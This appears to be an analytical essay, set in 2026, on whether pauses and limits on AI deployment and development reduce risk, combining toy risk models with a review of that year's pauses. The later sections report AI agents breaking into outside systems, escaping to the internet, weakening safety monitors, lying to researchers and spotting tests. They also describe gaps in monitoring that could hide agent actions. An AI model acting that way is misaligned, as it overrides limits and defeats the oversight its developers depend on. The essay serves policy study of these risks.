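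The result is different if people use the six months to improve their defences. If protection also grows by 10 percent a month during the limit, it keeps up with potential harm. Risk stays at 50, then rises to 100 instead of 140 when the limit ends. After that, it remains about 29 percent lower than it would have been, even though potential harm and protection grow at their old rates again.

| During the six months | Risk just after the limit ends | Total risk over two years, compared with no limit |
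|---|---|---|
| Deployment halved, protection grows 4% a month | 140 | 7% lower |
| Deployment halved, protection grows 10% a month | 100 | 33% lower |
| Deployment halved, protection stops growing | 177 | 17% higher |
| Deployment unchanged, potential harm grows only 4% a month | 100 | 26% lower |

By itself, halving deployment prevents only 7 percent of the two-year total, because the limit covers the six months when AI is least dangerous. If the limit also slowed the growth of protection from 4 to about 2.7 percent a month, the total would be the same as with no limit. The last row represents a limit on development, which slows the rise in capability but leaves people free to use existing models.

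These growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured how fast protection against AI grows. Other rates would give different percentages, but a temporary limit on deployment would still change later risk only if it affected capability or protection.

A lockdown may only postpone infections, but a fraud that a limit on AI prevents need not happen later. The 7 percent is therefore a real reduction, though a small one. Other harms may only be delayed. If nobody fixes a flaw in a hospital's software during the limit, attackers can still use it when the limit ends, much as a person who wasn't infected during a lockdown can still catch the disease afterward.

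### Risk per period and risk per step

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between "state risk", which accumulates with the time spent in a dangerous condition, and "step risk", which people run once, when they move to a new condition. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls step risk "transition risk", Toby Ord's term. Plainer names for the two are *risk per period* and *risk per step*.

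Selling a model that helps hackers creates a risk that adds up for as long as the model is on sale. If the chance of it leading to a serious attack is 1 percent a month, keeping it off the market for six months avoids a risk of about 6 percent. With an AI system that might escape human control, the risk comes mostly from the decision to switch it on. If the chance of disaster would be 10 percent in January and nobody learns anything by July, waiting until July does not reduce it.

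A risk per step depends on how much protection exists when AI reaches the dangerous level. In the simple model, halving deployment without speeding up protection doesn't change that amount. Slowing development for six months, as in the last row of the table, delays each later level of capability by about three and a half months. Protection is then about 15 percent higher when AI reaches the dangerous level, so the step is 13 percent less risky. The risk on any given date is 29 percent lower, but mostly because capability is lower on that date.

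Waiting also has a cost, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Binder's model weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. If m is the background risk per year and p(T) is the risk of the step after T years of waiting, the chance of surviving both is

e^(−mT) × (1 − p(T))

Bostrom (2026) concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best time to take the step is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk. Suppose a year of research would lower the risk of the step from 10 to 8 percent. The chance of success would rise from 90 to 92 percent, a proportional gain of 2.2 percent. Waiting that year is worthwhile only if the background risk is below 2.2 percent.

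### How long a delay is worth

In his model, Bostrom counts deaths from disease and old age as the background risk, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure both. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent.

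In the model, some delay is better than none when waiting makes AI safer. Suppose safety work cuts the risk that AI kills everyone by a tenth of its current level each year. Bostrom's assumptions then imply launching once the risk falls to about 19 percent, which takes about nine years if it starts at 50 percent. The acceptable risk is this high because, in the model, one person in 40 dies each year even without the launch.

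The model's low bar for launching depends on counting only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and notes that very long delays could be best if they are counted. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. If extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, the best delay is longer than the model suggests.

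Bostrom's point about when to wait depends less on that choice. Before a powerful system exists, safety researchers must work on weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after the system is ready, and then more slowly. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

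In another version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a risk of r fails with probability r. A system with an 80 percent risk passes only one test in five, but systems with risks of 10 and 20 percent both pass most of the time. Even with crude tests, a policy that responds to the results does better than a fixed delay, because the launch comes sooner when the system passes and later when it fails. This is some of the best theoretical support for tying AI limits to measurements. The result assumes that a system can't pass by recognising the test, but recent models might be able to.

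The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. Jones uses one model with a risk per period and another with a risk per step. In the first, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of use brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

v < g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the US, v is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. With these numbers, g/δ is 10, so society should use AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

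How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the value falls slowly (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years. By then, people would consume 55 times as much, and the accumulated risk of extinction would be one in three. If the value falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk (g/δ) is only 5, and society should not use AI at all.

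In the model with a risk per step, all the danger comes when society adopts AI. With a coefficient of 2, adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below 4.9 percent, or below 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate from other causes. Infinite consumption without longer lives raises the limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

Safety doesn't improve over time in either model, but Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until people can lower the risk. Based on the results, a pause would matter most if it made AI safe enough to be worth using. For example, reducing the yearly risk from 2 to 1 percent would turn an AI that society should never use into one worth using for years. If the risk was already well below the limit, a pause would mainly postpone the benefits.

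Bostrom's paper also describes Houlden's (2024) extension of Jones's work, which adds growth without AI and lets a pause make AI safer. In the original calculations, a pause was best only if safety improved quickly and people either cared a lot about the future or kept gaining from extra consumption. Houlden corrected an error in August 2025 and found further cases in which some pause was best, so the original results had understated how useful pauses are in the model.

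### Slowing development and protecting deployment

A company can slow its research and still sell its existing models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four rules that would mostly slow research while allowing those sales.

| Rule | What companies could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power goes to outside customers | Sell existing models | Companies could prepare training data for later |
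| At least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research | Use 5% to improve their models | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Train and sell newer models | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Outside assessors must put the risk below a maximum | Anything the assessors find safe enough | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

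The first row's rule for outside customers is a pause until the government can introduce a more flexible rule. The minimum shares in the second row would depend on AI capability. The government would measure capability, for example with Epoch AI's index, and change the shares if AI was improving too fast.

The rules the AI Futures Project wants are close to the reverse of a lockdown. In 2020, governments kept people apart while researchers rushed to develop vaccines. These rules would let people keep using AI while slowing the companies' own research. The companies might resist them less than a ban on sales, because they would keep most of their revenue. But the rules would do little about harm from existing models, such as fraud, and could increase it if companies sold more access to those models.

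The 25 percent of computing power reserved for safety research is meant to make protection grow. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. This would discourage them from using the computing power to improve their own models, because rivals could copy the work. But they might also keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The proposal therefore starts at about 5 percent and raises the share only if the research proves useful.

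The AI Futures Project projects the effects of the minimum shares by assuming that they start when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent of the computing power would. A company that had been using 60 percent of its computing power for research would then have the equivalent of 10 percent left, a cut of five-sixths.

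A constant share slows progress most while AI is still fairly weak, although the extra time would be more valuable later. The nine-month lag has more effect when AI is highly capable and if it starts to speed up its own development. The lag would also delay when an AI could sabotage research on its successor, and the public would get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them.

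The cap on assessed risk is meant to limit the danger directly. In the project's example, an 18-month race like the one in Gan's model carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Slowing down might reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. From that, the project derives a risk cap of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies.

If each company's risk is exactly 1 percent a month, the total risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. If the companies took 30 months, it would reach 60 percent. A monthly cap therefore limits the total risk only if the number of months is also limited. The cap works especially badly when the risk comes from each step, because a company could meet it by spreading the same dangerous step over a longer time.

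In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader of the proposal argued that no US law lets the government allocate computing power in this way, and that passing a new law and writing the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. A third pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit might slow its training. The AI Futures Project expects automated coding between 2027 and 2030, so a four-to-six-year process could easily finish too late.

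The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a similar but more conditional approach. It would give companies an incentive to move resources from the riskiest work to uses such as serving customers and developing applications once automated AI research passes a danger threshold.

### Catching up after a pause

felipecalerof argues that extra time is most useful in a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous ability for preparation to work well but doesn't have it yet. A six-month pause that ends before this window may add no time inside it. It could even leave less, because companies catch up when the pause ends and may then pass through the window faster than they would have otherwise.

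How much developers catch up after a pause depends on what the pause covers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make the same computing power go about 3.5 times as far each year. If the largest training runs also normally use four times as much computing power each year, their effective computing power grows 14-fold annually. If a government then freezes the size of training runs for six months while algorithms keep improving, developers end up with half the effective computing power they would have had, which puts them about three months behind at the normal pace. If they kept buying chips as planned during the freeze, they can make up those three months almost as soon as it ends.

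In the simple model, the six-month limit on development would cut the two-year risk by only 2 percent, instead of 26 percent, if development later caught up completely. Bostrom warns that a sudden jump could also be more dangerous than steady progress, since nobody would have had time to adapt to the models in between. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* identifies unused improvements in software as the main cause of such a jump. It also finds that reducing one unused advantage, such as spare hardware, can increase others.

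For these reasons, felipecalerof prefers several limits that companies face together:

- a hard cap on the computing power each company uses for research and development
- a tax that rises as the company gets closer to the cap
- a separate cap on single training runs

The cap on research slows the algorithmic progress that would continue during a pause on training. The tax lets the most valuable research go ahead. The cap on single runs stops a company from using its whole research allowance on one very large model. Companies could earn a higher research cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely, which would give them a reason to invest in protection. To address job losses, felipecalerof suggests a separate tax on AI use, with higher rates for more capable models.

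These limits can tighten or loosen gradually, so they need not end all at once. In the Covid-19 models, reopening before most people were immune led to a second wave, and lifting an AI limit before protection has improved could have a similar result. However, felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if danger appears very suddenly, if nobody can tell when it is close, or if preparation would take too long at any speed.

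The campaign group PauseAI wants to pause AI development with no set end date. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI accepts that development catching up after a pause is a serious concern. Chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so it would be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause that didn't restrict hardware. The group would therefore restrict relevant hardware research too, and end the pause only when developers know how to build AI safely. A long pause might itself slow hardware progress. As felipecalerof notes, chipmakers improve partly by producing and selling more chips, and they would sell fewer if AI companies had less use for them.

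A gradual limit that applies around the dangerous level therefore seems better than a short pause well before it. But it is hard to know when that level is near. Because measuring and acting take time, part of the restriction would have to start early, even though time is less valuable then.

### Leakage to other countries and open models

Suppose a limit halves the use of the best models, but half of the lost use moves to a model outside the rule. If that model is equally capable and well protected, total risk falls by 25 percent instead of 50. If it has only half the protection, each use that moves becomes twice as dangerous, and total risk doesn't fall. A weaker model would be less dangerous, so the limit's effect also depends on how close the alternatives are to the frontier.

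The main worry about leakage between countries is China. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American algorithms and training on the output of American models. A US slowdown would slow China too, but without the cooperation of other countries it could gain only about a year. If the companies used that year to protect their models from theft, the US might have a larger lead afterwards.

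An international agreement could provide much more time. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). PauseAI wants a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It argues that large projects would be hard to hide. That may be true of the largest training runs, but a secret project would get easier to run as algorithms improved during the agreement.

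A treaty could also create new dangers. Bostrom mentions that accusations of cheating could lead to conflict, and that a national security exemption could move AI work into the military. Enforcing the treaty might require so much surveillance that the surveillance itself would be dangerous.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because a government can't recall copies people already have, though it can restrict future releases. If an open model already has the dangerous ability, limiting commercial models will do little to stop determined criminals. Open models also limit how high the tax that felipecalerof proposes can go, because companies would switch to a free model if the tax became too high.

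Leakage also happens between companies in the same country. A cap that affects only the leading company lets its rivals catch up, and a closer race may give each more reason to cut corners. Companies could also evade limits through their customers, for example by selling computing power to a firm that uses it to produce training data, then buying the data back. To prevent such evasion, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do.

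Leakage is a smaller problem when a limit is short and applies to a single model with no close substitute. It gets worse the longer the limit lasts, because rivals have more time to build a substitute.

### Lost benefits and lost learning

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. At that rate, about 31 million people would die during a six-month delay. The delay itself would cause at most that many deaths, and probably far fewer, because new treatments would still need trials and factories.

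Most limits on development would also leave current AI in use. In an interview summarised by Reed, Geoffrey, who supports slowing down, says existing models are so far from full adoption (a "product overhang") that a pause need not halt economic growth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind innovation. A six-month delay to the next model makes little immediate difference to a hospital that has yet to adopt last decade's methods. The objection applies more strongly to limits on deployment, which take away benefits that people already have.

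If fewer people use AI, developers may also take longer to find its faults. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a widely used American tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The maker might have learned nothing about these failures by waiting another six months to sell it. In the simple model, a limit that stops protection from growing raises the two-year total by 17 percent.

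A small release, such as the beta tests that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, can provide much of this learning while exposing fewer people. PauseAI suggests letting approved training runs continue so that researchers can still learn from larger models. The nine-month lag would let the public use the newest models, but one reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about whether AI research done by those models was safe. Learning from use is a good reason to make limits partial, but not to release everything at once, particularly if a single failure could be irreversible.

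### Resilience in place of immunity

The closest counterpart to immunity for AI is *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm even when a dangerous model is available. A bank with up-to-date software and good backups is more resilient to an AI-assisted attack, whichever model the attacker uses.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving things as they are shouldn't become the goal.

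People who recover from an infection are often immune without anyone planning it, but resilience requires somebody to pay to replace old software or prepare for an attack. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that society invests too little in resilience because the costs fall on a few organisations and the benefits are spread widely. Companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how to respond when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes shared procedures and permanent bodies for coordinating the response, as in pandemic preparedness and nuclear safety.

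The externality that leads firms to deploy too much AI can also lead them to do too little repair work during a pause. A hospital company that is slow to fix its software in normal times may be just as slow when a government delays the next model by six months. The delay would help much more if it came with money for repairs, or if defenders got early access to the restricted model, as in Project Glasswing.

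Resilience may also grow too slowly for a short limit to matter. Kapoor and colleagues think that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI transforms society. That gives society some time even without a limit, but it also means hospitals, banks and governments will be slow to build defences. If a defence takes three years to build, a six-month delay provides only a sixth of the time needed. The defence must also work against later models. Later models can't exploit a flaw that has been patched, but training staff to recognise today's AI-generated fraud may not help against next year's, just as immunity to one variant of a virus may not protect against another.

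### What remains of premises 3 and 4

Premise 3 is true of deployment limits when the danger is a risk per period, such as misuse of a model that has no close substitute. Keeping the model from misusers then prevents some harm even if protection doesn't improve. For a risk per step, a delay helps only if protection improves before the step. The case for slowing development is stronger for this kind of risk, because it leaves more time to improve protection before AI reaches the dangerous level.

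Premise 4 is weakest for a short pause on training in one country, where other countries can continue and companies can train faster afterward. It is stronger for a gradual limit that covers research as well as training and applies to several leading countries. No government has tried such a limit, so its effects are much less certain than those of keeping a single model off the market for a few months.

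## The AI pauses and withdrawals of 2026

Several times in 2026, companies and the US government stopped work on particular AI systems or kept them from the public. These cases offer some direct evidence on whether protection improves during a restriction or the restriction only delays the danger.

| Case | What set it off | What stopped | How long | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
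| Claude Mythos Preview | Ability to find software flaws | General release | From April, with no end date | For later models of this kind, strong safeguards against misuse |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | A government decision | Sales | 19 days | A government decision |
| OpenAI's first pause | A break-in by its agents, and a very capable new model | Some training | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Better security and monitoring |
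| OpenAI's second pause | A research model's access to the internet | Training of its most capable models | About six days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release | Permanently | None |

None of these restrictions had a published numerical trigger like Germany's 100 cases per 100,000. OpenAI's first pause came closest to following a rule the company had written in advance.

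### Early access to Mythos Preview

When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April, members of Project Glasswing could use it to look for flaws in their software before most attackers had anything similar. This restriction could provide lasting protection because the flaws they repaired would stay repaired.

After a flaw is found, the software's makers still have to fix it and release a new version, and users have to install it. This can take months. Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, had a flaw in its source code that could let attackers run their own programs on other people's systems. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a code change in February fixed the root cause before anyone knew it was a security problem. But Brotli's developers didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the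 danger months later, so people using the released version remained exposed in the meantime. The thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found are therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone became.

The head start was also limited. In early September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave selected users the strongest cyber abilities first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that everyone else would get a version whose safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Those safeguards now had to stop any member of the public who tried to get past them. An organisation that hadn't fixed its software by then had lost much of the benefit of Anthropic's restraint.

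### The government's withdrawal of two models

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order of that month disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

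Customers were already using the two models, so the withdrawal interrupted legitimate work as well as any misuse. If misuse was steady over the year, 19 days without the models would prevent about 5 percent of a year's misuse, minus whatever moved to other models. A criminal who could wait until July would lose little. The withdrawal would reduce later harm only if Anthropic or someone else used the time to improve protection.

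Outsiders can't easily judge whether anyone did. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Secrecy may keep some dangerous details from attackers, but developers can't prepare if they don't know what the government is looking for. A published trigger would give them a reason to build the right safeguards before they reached it.

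In this case, the government was able to take a model off the market without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Many proposals to limit training would probably need one.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some news reports described the pause that followed as if it were about to begin, including ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from 18 August, describes it in the past tense. The company stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time:

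- Right after the break-in, it stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let them resume one by one as it secured them.
- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.
- From 7 August, it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.
- It held back its largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, a date that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms.

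The third step had a different trigger from the others. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that after new tests of Astra, the company could no longer rule out that the model was at the Critical level. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that point, and that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety.

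The Hugging Face break-in seems to have caused the two-week pause, and a capability test seems to have caused the additional limits on Astra. Astra played no part in the break-in, so the two triggers came within a few weeks of each other by coincidence. This timing makes it difficult to say what either trigger would have achieved alone.

OpenAI's safeguards improved during the pause. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly, so a single compromised program shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

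The new system still has a delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

Monitoring also slows research more than the two-week pause did, at least if it covers enough of the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If this applied to all of a company's computing power, the company would lose about a sixth of its capacity, equivalent to almost nine weeks of work a year. A lasting safety requirement can therefore restrict the pace of AI more than a short pause, even though it attracts less attention.

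The two-week pause was long enough to do some good because OpenAI already had many of the necessary tools. The company believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It needed to extend similar safeguards to its own research, which is much quicker than inventing a new way to control AI. A two-week pause would probably add little protection against a danger that researchers don't yet know how to address.

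Astra also did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's safety tests. It refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, so each successful request would have to do nearly five times as much harm to cancel the gain. The improvement matters less against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

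In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra may have suspected it was being tested, and OpenAI attributes its better behavior to several long-running projects, which began before the pause and so can't be credited to it.

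### What came to light afterwards

More incidents became public after training restarted. Evidence of a takeover by a different swarm of OpenAI's agents emerged in early September (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, before the pause, so they provide little evidence of whether it worked.

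Anthropic had similar trouble. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation. Like OpenAI, it paused because of what its models had done. It had earlier argued that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate need to pause, as long as it followed its safety rules.

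In September, after OpenAI's first pause, one of the company's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had spent much of August trying to prevent this kind of access, so the incident is the clearest evidence against the pause. The August measures may have made such incidents rarer or less serious, but they had not made research secure enough for OpenAI to keep training.

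### The second pause

OpenAI again stopped training its latest models on or about 25 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, notes that the decision came hours after the company disclosed summer incidents involving US government websites. In October, OpenAI instead linked the pause to the research model's internet access. The later account probably better explains what triggered the pause, because the earlier report relies partly on the timing of the two announcements.

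OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again. It restarted training on 1 October, about six days after stopping. By then, the company had barred internet access and assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

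One of the discoveries was the flaw in Brotli. Popular web software uses Brotli, so repairing the flaw also helped people unconnected to OpenAI. The second pause resembled Project Glasswing in that a powerful model improved defences both inside and outside the company. OpenAI could probably have run the same exercise without stopping its training, but the training would then have continued in environments that still contained the flaws.

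OpenAI could restart once it was confident in the new safeguards, and nobody outside the company had to agree. In October, BNN Bloomberg reported on a separate pilot review that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

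### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and do things beyond its assigned tasks. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, where such behavior could do the most damage.

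Weeks after OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, the next version failed the company's alignment tests. So good behavior in one model evidently doesn't carry over to the next the way a software patch or a monitoring system can. OpenAI has to achieve it again each time, possibly with a more capable model that is harder to test.

One advantage of using alignment tests as a trigger is that a company can train a model to misbehave less, but usually can't make its best model less capable without losing what makes it useful. A restriction based on misbehavior could therefore end when the danger has fallen, like Germany's restaurant closures. However, it would depend on tests that the model can't recognise, and recent models often detect that they may be in a test.

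OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. If the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed, the delay reduced a danger instead of just postponing it. But the evidence that it met the standard comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the danger from misuse remained.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), AISI reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did so in April.

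AISI tested the models with their safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. The result therefore measures what the models can do, not how often criminals could get them to do it. It also can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, because both always succeeded. But it does show how much OpenAI's safeguards have to block, compared with what its best model in July could do.

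### How far the pauses resemble on-off lockdowns

OpenAI paused training twice in less than three months, the second time only four weeks after restarting its largest run, and it expects to pause again. This looks like the British simulation, in which restrictions switched on and off with the number of patients in intensive care. In both cases, the activity resumed before protection was complete, and a new problem brought the restriction back.

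Infections fall during a lockdown, so each reopening starts with less danger than when the lockdown began. The AI pauses differed because OpenAI's models kept their abilities while training stopped, and capability was higher at each restart. In August, the company was securing its work on Astra, which it had not yet released. By the October restart, it had released Astra and trained a successor.

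Repeated pauses can therefore keep the danger steady only if protection grows as fast as potential harm over the whole cycle. In the simple model with potential harm growing by 10 percent a month and protection by 4 percent, suppose that a pause also adds a one-off improvement in protection. Risk is back at its earlier level after

ln(protection after the pause / protection before it) / ln(1.10/1.04)

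months. A 10 percent improvement lasts less than two months, and a 50 percent improvement lasts about seven. If potential harm grew by 20 percent a month, the 10 percent improvement would last about three weeks. These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate why pauses would have to become more frequent or more productive if AI progress sped up.

Protection may also weaken over time. In October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. A new virus variant can also evade immunity, but it does so through chance mutation and selection, whereas an AI agent may be able to read about a safeguard and look for a way to change it.

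A lockdown usually covers everyone in an area, whereas OpenAI's pauses covered one company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported. Acting alone makes sense when the danger is that a company's own agents will escape from its computers, but it does much less to reduce the danger that somebody will soon build a model that nobody can control.

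### Few cases and no comparison

All the cases here come from two companies, and nobody knows what would have happened at either one without the restrictions. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it might have introduced some of them anyway. A company that hadn't paused would be a useful comparison only if it had similar models and security and had searched for incidents as thoroughly.

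OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' activity after the July break-in and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving them. A wider search finds more cases, so the steady disclosures in the autumn are only weak evidence that OpenAI's agents were becoming more dangerous or that the first pause had failed.

Even a complete record of incidents would cover too little time. Suppose the research model's internet access was the only serious incident in the four weeks after the August restart. At the 95 percent confidence level, this is compatible with an average rate from one such incident every three years to more than one a week. Nobody could use those four weeks to distinguish a tenfold improvement in security from no improvement.

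The companies also choose what to disclose. A firm that announces a pause may want credit for being careful, and a firm that quietly stops a training run won't appear in any list of cases. OpenAI has been unusually open about its problems, which makes it easier to study but could make it look worse than rivals that disclose less. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the companies added safeguards, since several of their accounts give specific details, but have much less reason to be confident about how well those safeguards work.

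### The White House accord

On 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It takes a different approach from the pauses. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

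- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The reported text of the accord doesn't name a capability, test result or number of incidents that would oblige a company to stop training or withhold a model. A company has to correct the problems it finds, but it may apparently keep training while it does so. Mascellino notes that the accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating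 ambition*.

Permanent controls have some advantages over pauses. They apply before anything has gone wrong, and a company can't drop them as soon as the danger seems to have passed. The outside auditor could also check repairs like OpenAI's, which METR and Redwood had not verified. Depending on how much access the auditor gets, it might notice a faulty control before an agent finds it.

Even with controls and audits, if an auditor found a model too dangerous for a company's safeguards, the company would still have to decide whether to stop, knowing that its rivals might carry on. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and could use those meetings to agree on a common trigger for stopping. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police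 AI safety. If such a board had the power to stop a training run, it would need to decide what evidence would justify stopping and what evidence would allow the run to restart.
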